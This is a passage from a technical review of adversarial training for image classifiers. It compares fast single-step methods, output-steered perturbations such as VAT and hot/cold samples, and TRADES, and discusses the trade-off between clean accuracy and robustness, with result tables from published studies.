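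ZeroGrad, a method by Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues, sets the smallest gradient entries to zero before taking the sign, so each entry becomes −1, 0 or 1. De Jorge and colleagues tuned the method for every dataset and budget. In their tests, it avoided outright collapse but gave less robustness to large attacks than N-FGSM. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, ZeroGrad had 75.4% clean accuracy and 13.1% under PGD, compared with N-FGSM's 63.2% and 27.7%. Zeroing the entries weakens the training attack, so the network keeps more clean accuracy but learns less robustness.

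*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) changes the norm to prevent the collapse without adding noise. On CIFAR-100, however, one setting of the method, used alone, still overfitted catastrophically late in training. Removing or shrinking small entries reduces the risk, but the safe amount, like the safe step size, depends on the dataset.

### Single-step training in 2025 and 2026

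Differences in networks and training schedules long made these methods hard to compare. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reimplemented more than twenty fast methods and trained each three times for 100 epochs, with the same networks and settings. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack, with ε = 8/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Training time, CIFAR-10 |
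|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% / 37.3% | 39.5% / 16.6% | 33 min |
| Random-start FGSM | 77.7% / 43.1% | 49.0% / 21.4% | 32 min |
| ZeroGrad | 75.9% / 45.9% | 57.3% / 25.0% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% / 47.8% | 53.2% / 24.9% | 32 min |
| LIET | 80.7% / 50.0% | 50.5% / 26.6% | 43 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% / 50.5% | 57.6% / 26.9% | 117 min |

Pan and Yao kept the weights with the best accuracy under PGD on held-out images, so plain FGSM scores above zero here. If a run collapses, those weights come from before the collapse, when the network has also learned less about clean images.

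LIET, a 2025 method that removes label information during training, came within half a point of PGD training's accuracy under attack on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, it took well under half the training time. This result suggests that label leaking is still relevant to single-step training. On CIFAR-100, however, LIET's clean accuracy was seven points lower than PGD training's.

In November 2026, Pan introduced a method that repairs the collapse instead of trying to prevent it. The method keeps a running average of the weights, which replaces the current weights if accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value. Combined with a training loss that keeps the outputs for clean and altered images close together, this gave 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 27.2% on CIFAR-100. These results match PGD training on CIFAR-10 and slightly exceed it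 on CIFAR-100, with about half the computation.

The reset works only if the average it returns to is robust, so it cannot fix plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights. The outcome is also sensitive to when the reset happens. In one run, final accuracy was 50.6% with a threshold of eight points but 7.9% with a threshold of ten, which triggered the reset one epoch later. None of the four guarded CIFAR-10 runs ended in collapse, but as Pan notes, four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

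Teymourian and colleagues adjust the step size instead. Their method, SORA, compares the gradient g before the step with the gradient g′ after it:

v = (sign(g₁) · g′₁ + … + sign(gₙ) · g′ₙ) / (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|)

If the loss is linear, the two gradients are equal and v is 1. v usually shrinks as the loss curves more. SORA limits the next step to 0.02/(1 − v), up to a maximum of 2ε, and gives each pixel a random step between zero and that limit. At ε = 8/255, the maximum applies whenever v is above about 0.68. The adjustment adds little computation because training already computes almost everything the formula needs.

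On CIFAR-10, SORA kept the limit at its maximum for almost all of training. On PathMNIST it kept adjusting the limit, and reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and 84.9% clean accuracy, compared with 1.9% and 74.9% for N-FGSM. The researchers attribute SORA's success partly to variety in the step sizes, but in their PathMNIST tests the adaptive limit mattered much more. Removing the random step sizes lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the adaptive limit lowered it to 17.2%.

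Single-step training can therefore match PGD training on the standard image datasets at 8/255, but its reliability on other data is much less certain. N-FGSM failed on PathMNIST although it worked on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and Pan's method has no published result on PathMNIST. Anyone applying single-step training to a new kind of data, including time series, would need to test the model regularly during training with a strong iterative attack.

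## Image training samples steered by the network's outputs

FGSM and PGD training follow the gradient of the loss on the correct label. Other image methods choose the alteration from the network's class scores, probabilities or hidden layers, so they are related to Out-Sign-Grad. Most of them raise clean accuracy. The evidence on robustness is less convincing, because researchers often tested these methods on stored samples or against weak attacks.

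### Raising one class score and lowering another

Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, wanted many different adversarial samples from each training image. FGSM gives only one direction per image. Their hot/cold method gives one for every wrong class:

1. Read the class scores from the layer before softmax.
2. Choose a wrong class as "hot" and treat the true class as "cold".
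3. Give the hot class a weight equal to the absolute value of its score, the cold class a weight of minus its score, and every other class a weight of zero.
4. Multiply each class's score gradient by its weight and add the results. This gives a direction in the image.
5. Move the image along this direction until the network changes its answer, then search for the smallest step that has this effect.

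The loss gradient is also a weighted sum of the score gradients, where each class's weight is its probability minus its label. The table compares these weights for a hypothetical three-class network.

| Class | Score | Weight in the loss gradient | Hot/cold, nearest wrong class | Hot/cold, other wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | 6 | −0.0189 | −6 | −6 |
| Nearest wrong class | 2 | +0.0180 | +2 | 0 |
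| Other wrong class | −1 | +0.0009 | 0 | +1 |

The third class has almost no effect on the loss gradient, so FGSM would rarely produce a sample that resembles it. Hot/cold can target that class directly. But the hot/cold weights do not add up to zero, so the hot/cold direction can change while every prediction stays the same, as can the gradient of a single score.

Rozsa and colleagues compared hot/cold samples with FGSM samples and with samples that follow the raw loss gradient. They trained three copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. They then fine-tuned each copy three times on its own altered images, in a different random order each time, and averaged the nine results.

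| Fine-tuning samples | Error on clean digits | Error on altered digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94% | 64.2% |
| FGSM | 0.79% | 31.1% |
| Raw loss gradient | 0.70% | 29.6% |
| Hot/cold, five classes, signs only | 0.73% | 29.3% |
| Hot/cold, five classes | 0.72% | 21.5% |
| Hot/cold, nine classes | 0.68% | 21.1% |
| Hot/cold, nine classes, steps 5% longer | 0.67% | 14.9% |
| One million randomly distorted digits | 0.70% | 48.4% |

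All the methods reduced the clean error, but the best hot/cold version beat the raw loss gradient by only two or three images in 10,000, which is within the spread between runs. It also used about 340,000 altered images, compared with 37,663 for the raw gradient. Aiming at particular classes therefore added little to clean accuracy.

Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that raw-gradient samples are too easy to be useful in training. The raw gradient did well here, where the search for a suitable step size moved each sample far enough to fool the network, so none was too easy when it was made.

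The errors on altered digits are harder to interpret. The test set had 70,000 samples of 14 types. Twelve types were versions of hot/cold, which favours networks trained on hot/cold samples. The samples came from the three original LeNets and, as in the 2019 time-series study, nobody attacked the retrained networks with their own gradients, so an error of 14.9% is weak evidence about white-box robustness.

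Rozsa and colleagues also varied how much the training samples differed from the originals, using a similarity score that aligns two images and then compares their brightness, contrast and structure. A score of 1 means the images are identical. Fine-tuning on samples scoring 0.8 to 0.9 gave the lowest clean error, 0.82%, with 8.1% error on altered digits. Samples scoring 0.25 to 0.5 gave the lowest error on altered digits, 5.2%, but raised the clean error to 1.34%, which was worse than without fine-tuning.

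A preliminary test on ImageNet is less informative. The researchers fine-tuned GoogLeNet, a much larger network, on the ordinary training images plus about 250,000 hot/cold samples, and its error on clean images was 30.6%. They report a gain of 0.000207 percentage points per added image, which cannot be right because it would add up to about 52 points. They also give no result for a network fine-tuned equally long without the added samples.

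### Moving where the probabilities change most

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) finds the small change to an image that most alters the network's whole set of class probabilities, then penalises the network for that alteration. The network's current prediction serves as a "virtual" label, so the method also works on unlabelled images. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced VAT, and *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) tested it more widely.

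Let pₖ be the probability of class k for the original image z, and qₖ(r) its probability after a change r. VAT measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(r) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ(r))

It seeks the r that makes D largest, subject to a limit ε on the Euclidean length of r. FGSM would start by computing the gradient at the original image, but here that gradient is always zero:

∂D/∂rᵢ = −Σₖ (pₖ/qₖ) · ∂qₖ/∂rᵢ

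At r = 0 every qₖ equals pₖ, so the right-hand side becomes minus the derivative of the sum of the softmax probabilities, which is zero for every input.

The original image sits at the bottom of a bowl, where D is zero and rises in most directions. Near the bottom,

D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. The best r points along the direction of greatest curvature, the leading eigenvector of H. Computing H for an image would take too long, so VAT finds this direction by power iteration:

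1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Move the image a millionth of a unit along d and compute the gradient of D there. Just off the bottom of the bowl the gradient is no longer zero, and it is proportional to Hd.
3. Rescale this gradient to length 1 and use it as the new d. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if necessary.
4. Multiply d by ε to get the change r.

Each pass multiplies every component of d by the curvature in that direction, so the direction with the highest curvature soon dominates. Suppose two directions have curvatures of 9 and 1, and the random start has components of 0.6 and 0.8 along them. After one pass the components are 5.4 and 0.8, or 0.99 and 0.15 after rescaling. D rises from 43% of its maximum to 98%.

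One pass was enough in practice. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images, Miyato and colleagues found error rates of 14.18% with one pass, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. This is partly because softmax over ten classes gives H at most nine directions with curvature, so the first pass removes all other components of the random start.

With two classes, the only such direction is the gradient of a class probability or its exact opposite, depending on the random start. For the earlier classifier of four readings, which gave the true class a probability of 0.646, a VAT step of Euclidean length 0.4, the same length as the FGSM step, changes this probability to either 0.401 or 0.832. Half of the steps make the true class more probable. A step that raises the true class's probability would defeat the purpose of Out-Sign-Grad, but VAT penalises any change in the probabilities, so both directions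 train the network to keep its output steady.

### Random directions as a control for VAT

Miyato and colleagues tested how much the direction matters by training networks with the same penalty but without the power iteration, so the change went in a random direction. The table gives error rates on clean test images.

| Dataset | Labelled images | No penalty | Random direction | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
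| MNIST | 60,000 | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | – | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| MNIST | 100 | – | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | – | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | – | 18.56% | 14.87% |

With all the labels, random directions achieved about half of VAT's improvement. Random signs helped much less against attacks in the MNIST tests of Goodfellow and colleagues. Noise can evidently help a network classify ordinary images while doing little for its robustness, though Rand-Grad lowered clean accuracy on time series.

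VAT also had a lower error on MNIST than adversarial training that used the labels. Training on loss-gradient samples gave an error of 0.79% with a limit on the change to each pixel and 0.71% with a limit on the change's Euclidean length. VAT misclassified only seven fewer images in 10,000 than the second method, but this shows that choosing directions without labels did not increase the error on MNIST.

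In their 2015 MNIST tests, Miyato and colleagues tried lengths of 5 to 15 for the random changes and 1 to 3 for VAT, and used the best length for each. This was a more generous test of random changes than Rand-Grad, which had to use the same step sizes as Out-Sign-Grad. Longer steps partly make up for the weakness of a random direction. At a given length, the random penalty depends on the average curvature over all directions, while VAT's depends on the largest. If nearly all the curvature is in one direction, the random penalty on a 784-pixel digit is 784 times smaller than VAT's, and random steps would have to be 28 times as long to make up for it.

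Random directions also make training noisier, because the penalty changes from one draw to the next. On MNIST, the noise in the penalty's gradient reached three times VAT's level. Miyato and colleagues therefore averaged nine random directions at each update, which cuts the noise to a third, and tuned the penalty's weight. VAT still did better, so its advantage must come partly from the direction it uses.

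### Does VAT make networks robust?

Miyato and colleagues tested robustness on CIFAR-10 with images altered by VAT's own method, using a VAT-trained network to compute the changes for one set and an ordinary network for the other. The VAT-trained network made far fewer mistakes on both sets when the changes were small enough for people to still recognise the images. However, the test used the same single-step attack as training, so it could easily miss masked gradients.

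*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) replaced VAT's single step with PGD, because earlier work had found that robustness requires strong training attacks. Its penalty is almost the same as the one in TRADES, but it also applied the penalty to unlabelled images. With 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, the PGD version was 6.4 points more accurate under a 20-step attack than a version of VAT adapted to limit the change to each pixel. On SVHN the difference was 1.6 points.

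The adapted VAT beat the best training on labelled images alone by about 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on SVHN, figures inferred from the PGD version's leads of 12.9 and 16.9 points over the same baseline. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that a VAT-like penalty on unlabelled images gave only minor gains under a projected-gradient attack. Results were much better when a network labelled the extra images once and those fixed labels were then used in adversarial training.

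Uesato and colleagues also got their best results by combining the penalty with fixed labels of this kind. Using 200,000 extra images and the same network design as TRADES, they reached 85.9% accuracy on clean images and 53.4% under MultiTargeted, an attack stronger than PGD with random restarts. TRADES reached 84.9% and 52.6%. An attack without gradients did no more damage than PGD, which makes gradient masking less likely. The extra images and fixed labels probably account for much of the improvement over TRADES, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the penalty.

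### Random directions in score space

A method can also use randomness in the outputs instead of the pixels. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, did this to find better starting points for PGD:

1. Draw one random number between −1 and 1 for each class.
2. Multiply each class score by its number and add the results.
3. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the image, and move every pixel along its sign, staying within the budget.
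4. Repeat step 3 once, then run PGD on the loss as usual. Draw new numbers for each restart.

On CIFAR-10 this method uses ten random numbers, whereas ordinary random starts use 3,072, one per pixel value. Ordinary starts differ widely in their pixel values, but the effects of those pixels on each score mostly cancel, as the effects of random signs do in Rand-Grad. In the new method, the effects of all the pixels add up to move the scores in the direction set by the ten numbers.

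Tashiro and colleagues measured the average distance between a robust CIFAR-10 network's scores for different starting points. The distance was 0.38 with uniform noise and 6.41 with their method. Running PGD for the same number of steps gave only 0.43, presumably because PGD uses the same objective from every start.

They then compared the two kinds of start using 20 restarts and the same total number of steps. The new starts lowered an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 46.1% to 44.5%, and an ImageNet network's from 43.5% to 42.3%. On MNIST the difference was only 0.1 percentage points. With more steps, the new starts lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 44.0%, matching MultiTargeted while using 3,000 gradient steps per image instead of 180,000.

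Varied outputs are still useful in newer attacks. Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, designed an attack that moves farther between steps so that it searches more of the wrong classes. It lowered accuracy more than two leading attacks did on over 90% of 30 robust networks, although usually by less than one percentage point.

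The effect also transfers between networks. When Tashiro and colleagues computed the directions on one ImageNet network and applied them to another, the second network's scores spread about ten times as far as with random noise. Directions from an untrained network had no such effect. This supports Out-Sign-Grad's assumption that a trained network's output gradients can move another network's outputs, but it doesn't show whether training on the resulting samples makes a network robust.

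### Diversified starts in fast adversarial training

Wang, Xu and Wang (2020), in *Initializing Perturbations in Multiple Directions for Fast Adversarial Training*, use these starts in FGSM training. For each batch, they begin from either uniform noise or the previous batch's perturbation, take one or two steps of random size along a random direction in score space, and then take one FGSM step on the labelled loss. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for a budget of 8/255.

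| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from uniform noise | 84.0% | 45.3% | 26 |
| The same with one diversified step | 87.2% | 44.1% | 41 |
| The same with two diversified steps | 86.4% | 45.6% | 55 |
| FGSM from the previous alteration | 86.0% | 42.4% | 25 |
| The same with one diversified step | 85.0% | 45.3% | 40 |
| The same with two diversified steps | 88.1% | 45.9% | 54 |

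Compared with ordinary random-start FGSM, the diversified versions were one to four points more accurate on clean images and about equal under PGD. The best of them gained 0.7 points under PGD, little more than the standard error for 10,000 test images, and took twice as long to train. Wang and colleagues also list PGD training at 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under PGD, but Mądry and colleagues published those figures for a different network, so they are a poor baseline here.

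The higher clean accuracy may come from a weaker training attack. A diversified start pushes many pixels to the edge of the budget, and an FGSM step that points inwards then returns them close to their original values. If every pixel starts at the edge and the loss gradient is equally likely to point inwards or outwards, the typical length of the final change is 73% of FGSM's, compared with 89% for a uniform start.

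Wang and colleagues say that their method solves catastrophic overfitting, but they trained for only 30 epochs, and the ordinary random-start network in their table didn't collapse either. According to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023), random starts delay the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to epoch 70 but don't prevent it. So a 30-epoch run is too short to show that diversified starts work better than random ones.

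The starting point may also not be the deciding factor. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), FGSM training without random starts remained usable when training switched to PGD for a few batches after each collapse. The paper concludes that successful FGSM training depends on recovering from these collapses. Diversified starts might help a network recover, but testing this would require longer runs.

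### Perturbing hidden layers

*Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training* (Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2017) alters the activations, the values that a network's hidden layers pass on, instead of the images. During each batch, the method stores the signs of the loss gradient at several layers, then adds them, multiplied by a small step size, to the activations of the next batch. Training already computes these gradients, so the method adds almost no computation.

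Although the stored signs come from other images, usually of other classes, adding them throughout an ordinary CIFAR-10 network reduced its accuracy from 92.4% to 21.7%. FGSM at the same nominal step size reduced it to 41.6%. Adding the stored signs only to the input had almost no effect. Harmful directions therefore seem to transfer between images much better in hidden layers than in pixels.

Training with these perturbations raised clean accuracy on every network tested. For a VGG network and two ResNets, the gains were 0.6 to 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 to 3.2 on CIFAR-100. A wide residual network, which was already more accurate, gained about 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100 over its published results. On ImageNet, the older network AlexNet gained 3.1 points. Another CIFAR-10 experiment compared them with FGSM training:

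| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM, step 0.02 | FGSM, step 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 67.5% | 34.7% |
| FGSM samples at the input | 88.7% | 86.4% | 77.1% |
| FGSM gradients at hidden layers | 90.9% | 87.8% | 69.9% |
| Previous batch's gradients at hidden layers | 91.2% | 88.0% | 68.4% |

The layerwise method gave better clean accuracy than FGSM training and slightly better resistance to small steps, but it was nearly nine points worse at the largest step. This may be because it trains the network against hidden activations that no small change to an image could produce. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested only with FGSM, and networks that resist FGSM can fail completely against PGD, so the table is good evidence about clean accuracy but weak evidence about robustness.

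### Which gains hold up under strong attacks

| Method | Effect on clean accuracy | Evidence of robustness | Strength of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot/cold samples | Higher on MNIST | Fewer errors on stored samples from the original networks | Weak: no attack on the retrained networks |
| VAT | Higher on MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Fewer errors on VAT's own samples; an adapted version also gained under an iterative attack | Moderate |
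| VAT-like penalty with PGD, extra images and fixed labels | One point above TRADES | Slightly above TRADES | Strong: MultiTargeted and an attack without gradients |
| Diversified starts in FGSM training | One to four points above random-start FGSM | About equal to random-start FGSM | Moderate: PGD only |
| Layerwise training | Higher on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet | Better than ordinary training under FGSM | Weak: FGSM only |

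Steering samples by the outputs can produce real robustness, but the best evidence for this comes from training that recomputes the samples with PGD. Out-Sign-Grad's fixed samples are more like the hot/cold samples, whose effect on white-box robustness is still unknown.

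## What adversarial samples cost in clean accuracy

The evidence for white-box robustness is much stronger for PGD training than for training on fixed samples, but PGD training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. The drop is small on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 99.2% clean accuracy when trained on clean digits and 98.8% when trained on PGD samples with ε = 0.3. The PGD-trained network kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest PGD attack, while a single FGSM step reduced the accuracy of the network trained on clean digits to 6.4%.

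Clean accuracy falls much more on CIFAR-10. The table gives results for a residual network and a version with layers ten times as wide, both trained and attacked with a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Training samples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | Clean | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Standard width | FGSM | 87.4% | 0.0% |
| Standard width | PGD | 79.4% | 43.7% |
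| Ten times wider | Clean | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Ten times wider | FGSM | 90.3% | 0.0% |
| Ten times wider | PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |

PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points on the standard network and 7.9 on the wide one. The extra width raised accuracy under PGD by only two points, so its main benefit was a smaller loss of clean accuracy. FGSM training at this budget lowered clean accuracy by about five points and gave no protection against PGD.

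Mądry and colleagues explain the effect of network size geometrically. An ordinary classifier's boundary only has to pass between the training examples, while a robust one's must avoid a whole box around each example, which generally requires a more complicated shape. Some of their small MNIST networks failed to learn such a boundary and gave every digit the same label under PGD training, although they learned to classify digits when trained normally.

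### The budget and the share of clean samples

The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the perturbation budget. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained networks at several budgets, using either PGD samples alone or batches that were half clean. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under an attack with the same budget as in training.

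| Dataset and ε | Clean samples only | Half clean, half PGD | PGD samples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.3% / 29.5% | 99.4% / 95.3% | 99.4% / 95.1% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 99.3% / 0.1% | 99.2% / 90.8% | 99.0% / 92.9% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.3% / 0.0% | 99.2% / 89.5% | 97.4% / 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 92.2% / 1.0% | 90.1% / 69.1% | 89.6% / 69.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 92.2% / 0.1% | 88.3% / 55.6% | 86.5% / 57.8% |
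| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.2% / 0.0% | 84.7% / 37.6% | 79.6% / 41.9% |

Training on PGD samples alone reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.6 points at the smallest perturbation budget and 12.6 at the largest. Mixing in clean images at 8/255 recovered five points of clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack by more than four. The trade-off was far better on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where mixing recovered 1.8 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.4 under attack. At ε = 0.1 on MNIST, adversarial training did not measurably reduce clean accuracy.

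### TRADES and its weight

TRADES turns this balance into an explicit setting. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across. The standard-width PGD network above has a natural error of 20.6% and a robust error of at least 56.3%, so its boundary error, the difference between the two, is at least 35.7%.

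Error counts have no useful gradient, so the TRADES loss replaces them with two smooth terms. The loss on clean examples replaces natural error, and the divergence between the network's predictions for the clean and altered versions, multiplied by the weight w, replaces boundary error. Setting w = 0 gives ordinary training. When w is very large, the best solution is a network that gives the same probabilities for every input. No attack can change that network's predictions, but they are useless.

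The weight affects which network has the lower training loss. In an invented example, one two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 on the worst altered copy, while another gives it 0.7 on the clean image and 0.6 on the altered copy.

| Network | Clean loss | Divergence | Total, w = 1 | Total, w = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.105 | 0.226 | 0.332 | 1.463 |
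| Cautious | 0.357 | 0.022 | 0.378 | 0.486 |

The training loss is lower for the confident network at w = 1 and for the cautious one at w = 6, although both networks label both versions correctly. A high weight therefore discourages confident outputs even on examples whose labels an attacker cannot flip, and this can make the network worse at telling other examples apart.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues trained networks at each of three weight settings. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet images into a few broad classes, such as dogs and birds. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD.

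| Dataset and ε | Ordinary | PGD training | TRADES, w = 1 | TRADES, w = 3 | TRADES, w = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller network, 0.1 | 99.2% / 59.8% | 99.3% / 97.2% | 99.3% / 96.6% | 99.0% / 96.7% | 97.5% / 93.7% |
| MNIST, larger network, 0.1 | 99.5% / 86.0% | 99.5% / 98.0% | 99.6% / 98.1% | 99.6% / 98.5% | 99.6% / 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 93.8% / 0.0% | 83.5% / 43.5% | 85.0% / 43.7% | 85.6% / 46.6% | 84.5% / 48.6% |
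| Restricted ImageNet, 0.005 | 93.5% / 7.9% | 90.3% / 82.3% | 92.3% / 79.9% | 90.8% / 82.3% | 88.9% / 82.1% |

Raising the weight did not always trade clean accuracy for accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 1 to 6 increased accuracy under attack by five points and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. On Restricted ImageNet, raising it from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by nearly two points without improving accuracy under attack. On MNIST, raising it from 3 to 6 lowered both accuracies for the smaller network but slightly raised both for the larger one, which is consistent with the argument about network size.

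### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras and colleagues argue that part of the loss in clean accuracy may be unavoidable, and they prove this for an artificial problem with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Many weak features each follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is small. An attacker can change every feature by up to 2η.

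Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each is almost useless alone, but their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01. An attacker who moves each weak feature by 0.06 against the label changes that mean to −0.03y, but can't turn a strong feature of +1 into −1.

| Basis for the answer | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy, ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| One weak feature | 51.2% | 48.8% |
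| Average of all weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% |

A classifier that combines the strong and weak features still faces a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. In 5% of clean examples, the strong feature is wrong, so it points to one class while the weak features point to the other. The attack creates the same conflict in the remaining 95% of examples, where the strong feature is right. The classifier can't tell the two cases apart, so if it classifies one correctly, it must misclassify the other.

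A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of the clean conflicts. It therefore correctly classifies at most a fifth of the attacked conflicts, or 19% of all examples. In general, if the clean error is at most δ, attacked accuracy is at most 19δ. More training data would not change this limit, which comes from the problem itself.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern on real images when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. When they trained ordinary classifiers on the most informative pixels and then gradually added weaker ones, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

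Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, object that the attack in the artificial problem does not produce proper adversarial examples by their definition. With the numbers above, an example with y = +1 and a strong feature of +1 might have weak features that average 0.03. The attack shifts that average to −0.03, and examples with the resulting values come from class −1 about 3.5 million times as often as from class +1, so anyone who knew how the data were generated would change the label. On this view, the classifier's new answer is reasonable, and the supposed conflict between robustness and clean accuracy arises because the original label is still counted as correct.

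The objection is strong for the artificial problem but weaker for photographs. People still see the original object after a change of 8/255, so the label remains correct by human judgment, even if the altered pixels contain statistical evidence for another class.

### Distances between real classes

Yang and colleagues argue that a model can be robust on standard image datasets without losing clean accuracy. They measured the distance between each image and the nearest training image of another class, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel value.

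| Dataset | Smallest distance from test to training set | Smallest distance within the training set | Attack budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The SVHN figure excludes three faulty examples, and Restricted ImageNet also has a few duplicates and noisy images. All the distances exceed 2ε, so the boxes of possible adversarial samples around images of different classes do not overlap.

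If examples of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfect for any budget smaller than r. An altered input is less than r from its original, so it is more than r from every other class and is still classified correctly. Yang and colleagues prove this and conclude that the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy results from current training methods.

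Their measurements cover only the images in the datasets, so they support a narrower conclusion. The artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though no classifier can be both accurate and robust on new examples of it. With 50,000 training examples and 10,000 weak features, the closest pair from different classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, over thirty times the required 0.12. In high dimensions, random variation alone keeps samples far apart, so wide gaps between them are weak evidence of whether the full classes overlap.

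The training results are better evidence for Yang and colleagues' view. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 93.5% of attacked training images but only 43.5% of attacked test images. For clean images, it correctly classified 99.8% of the training set and 83.5% of the test set. The network had enough capacity to be both accurate and robust on its training images, but much of that ability did not carry over to new ones.

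Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, closed some of the gap in clean accuracy. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with w = 3 from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. The ordinary network with dropout had 96.7% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best TRADES network was still more than seven points behind ordinary training in clean accuracy. Overfitting explains part of the loss, and perhaps most of it on SVHN, but better regularisation has not eliminated it.

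### Correct labels can still mislead

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding even correctly labelled examples can reduce a classifier's clean accuracy when data are scarce. A small regression problem with invented numbers illustrates how.

Suppose the correct answer is always x₁, and a second input, x₂, is irrelevant. The two inputs are independent and have mean zero, with mean squares of 1 for x₁ and 10 for x₂. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and when several pairs of weights fit the data, training picks the smallest pair. The original training examples contain no information about either weight.

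| Training data | w₁ | w₂ | Average squared error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| One more example: x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, answer 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| The same, with extra unlabelled inputs | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The added example is correct, but it does not show which input accounts for the output. The smallest weights that fit it attribute the output equally to both inputs. The half wrongly attributed to x₂ raises the error on new data because x₂ varies so much. A few more varied examples would determine both weights and bring the error to zero.

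The last row shows the principle behind robust self-training, the remedy Raghunathan and colleagues propose. An ordinary model first labels a large set of unlabelled inputs. The new model must then fit the added example while keeping its predictions close to those labels. Changing w₂ would alter the predictions on the unlabelled inputs far more than changing w₁, so the new model fits the added example almost entirely through w₁.

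The same problem could arise with adversarial samples, which change many features at once but keep the same label. When Yang and colleagues tried robust self-training on CIFAR-10 without extra unlabelled images, clean accuracy was between 83.9% and 85.1%, compared with 83.5% for PGD training. This small gain is consistent with the example, where the improvement depends on the extra inputs.

### Separate statistics for altered samples

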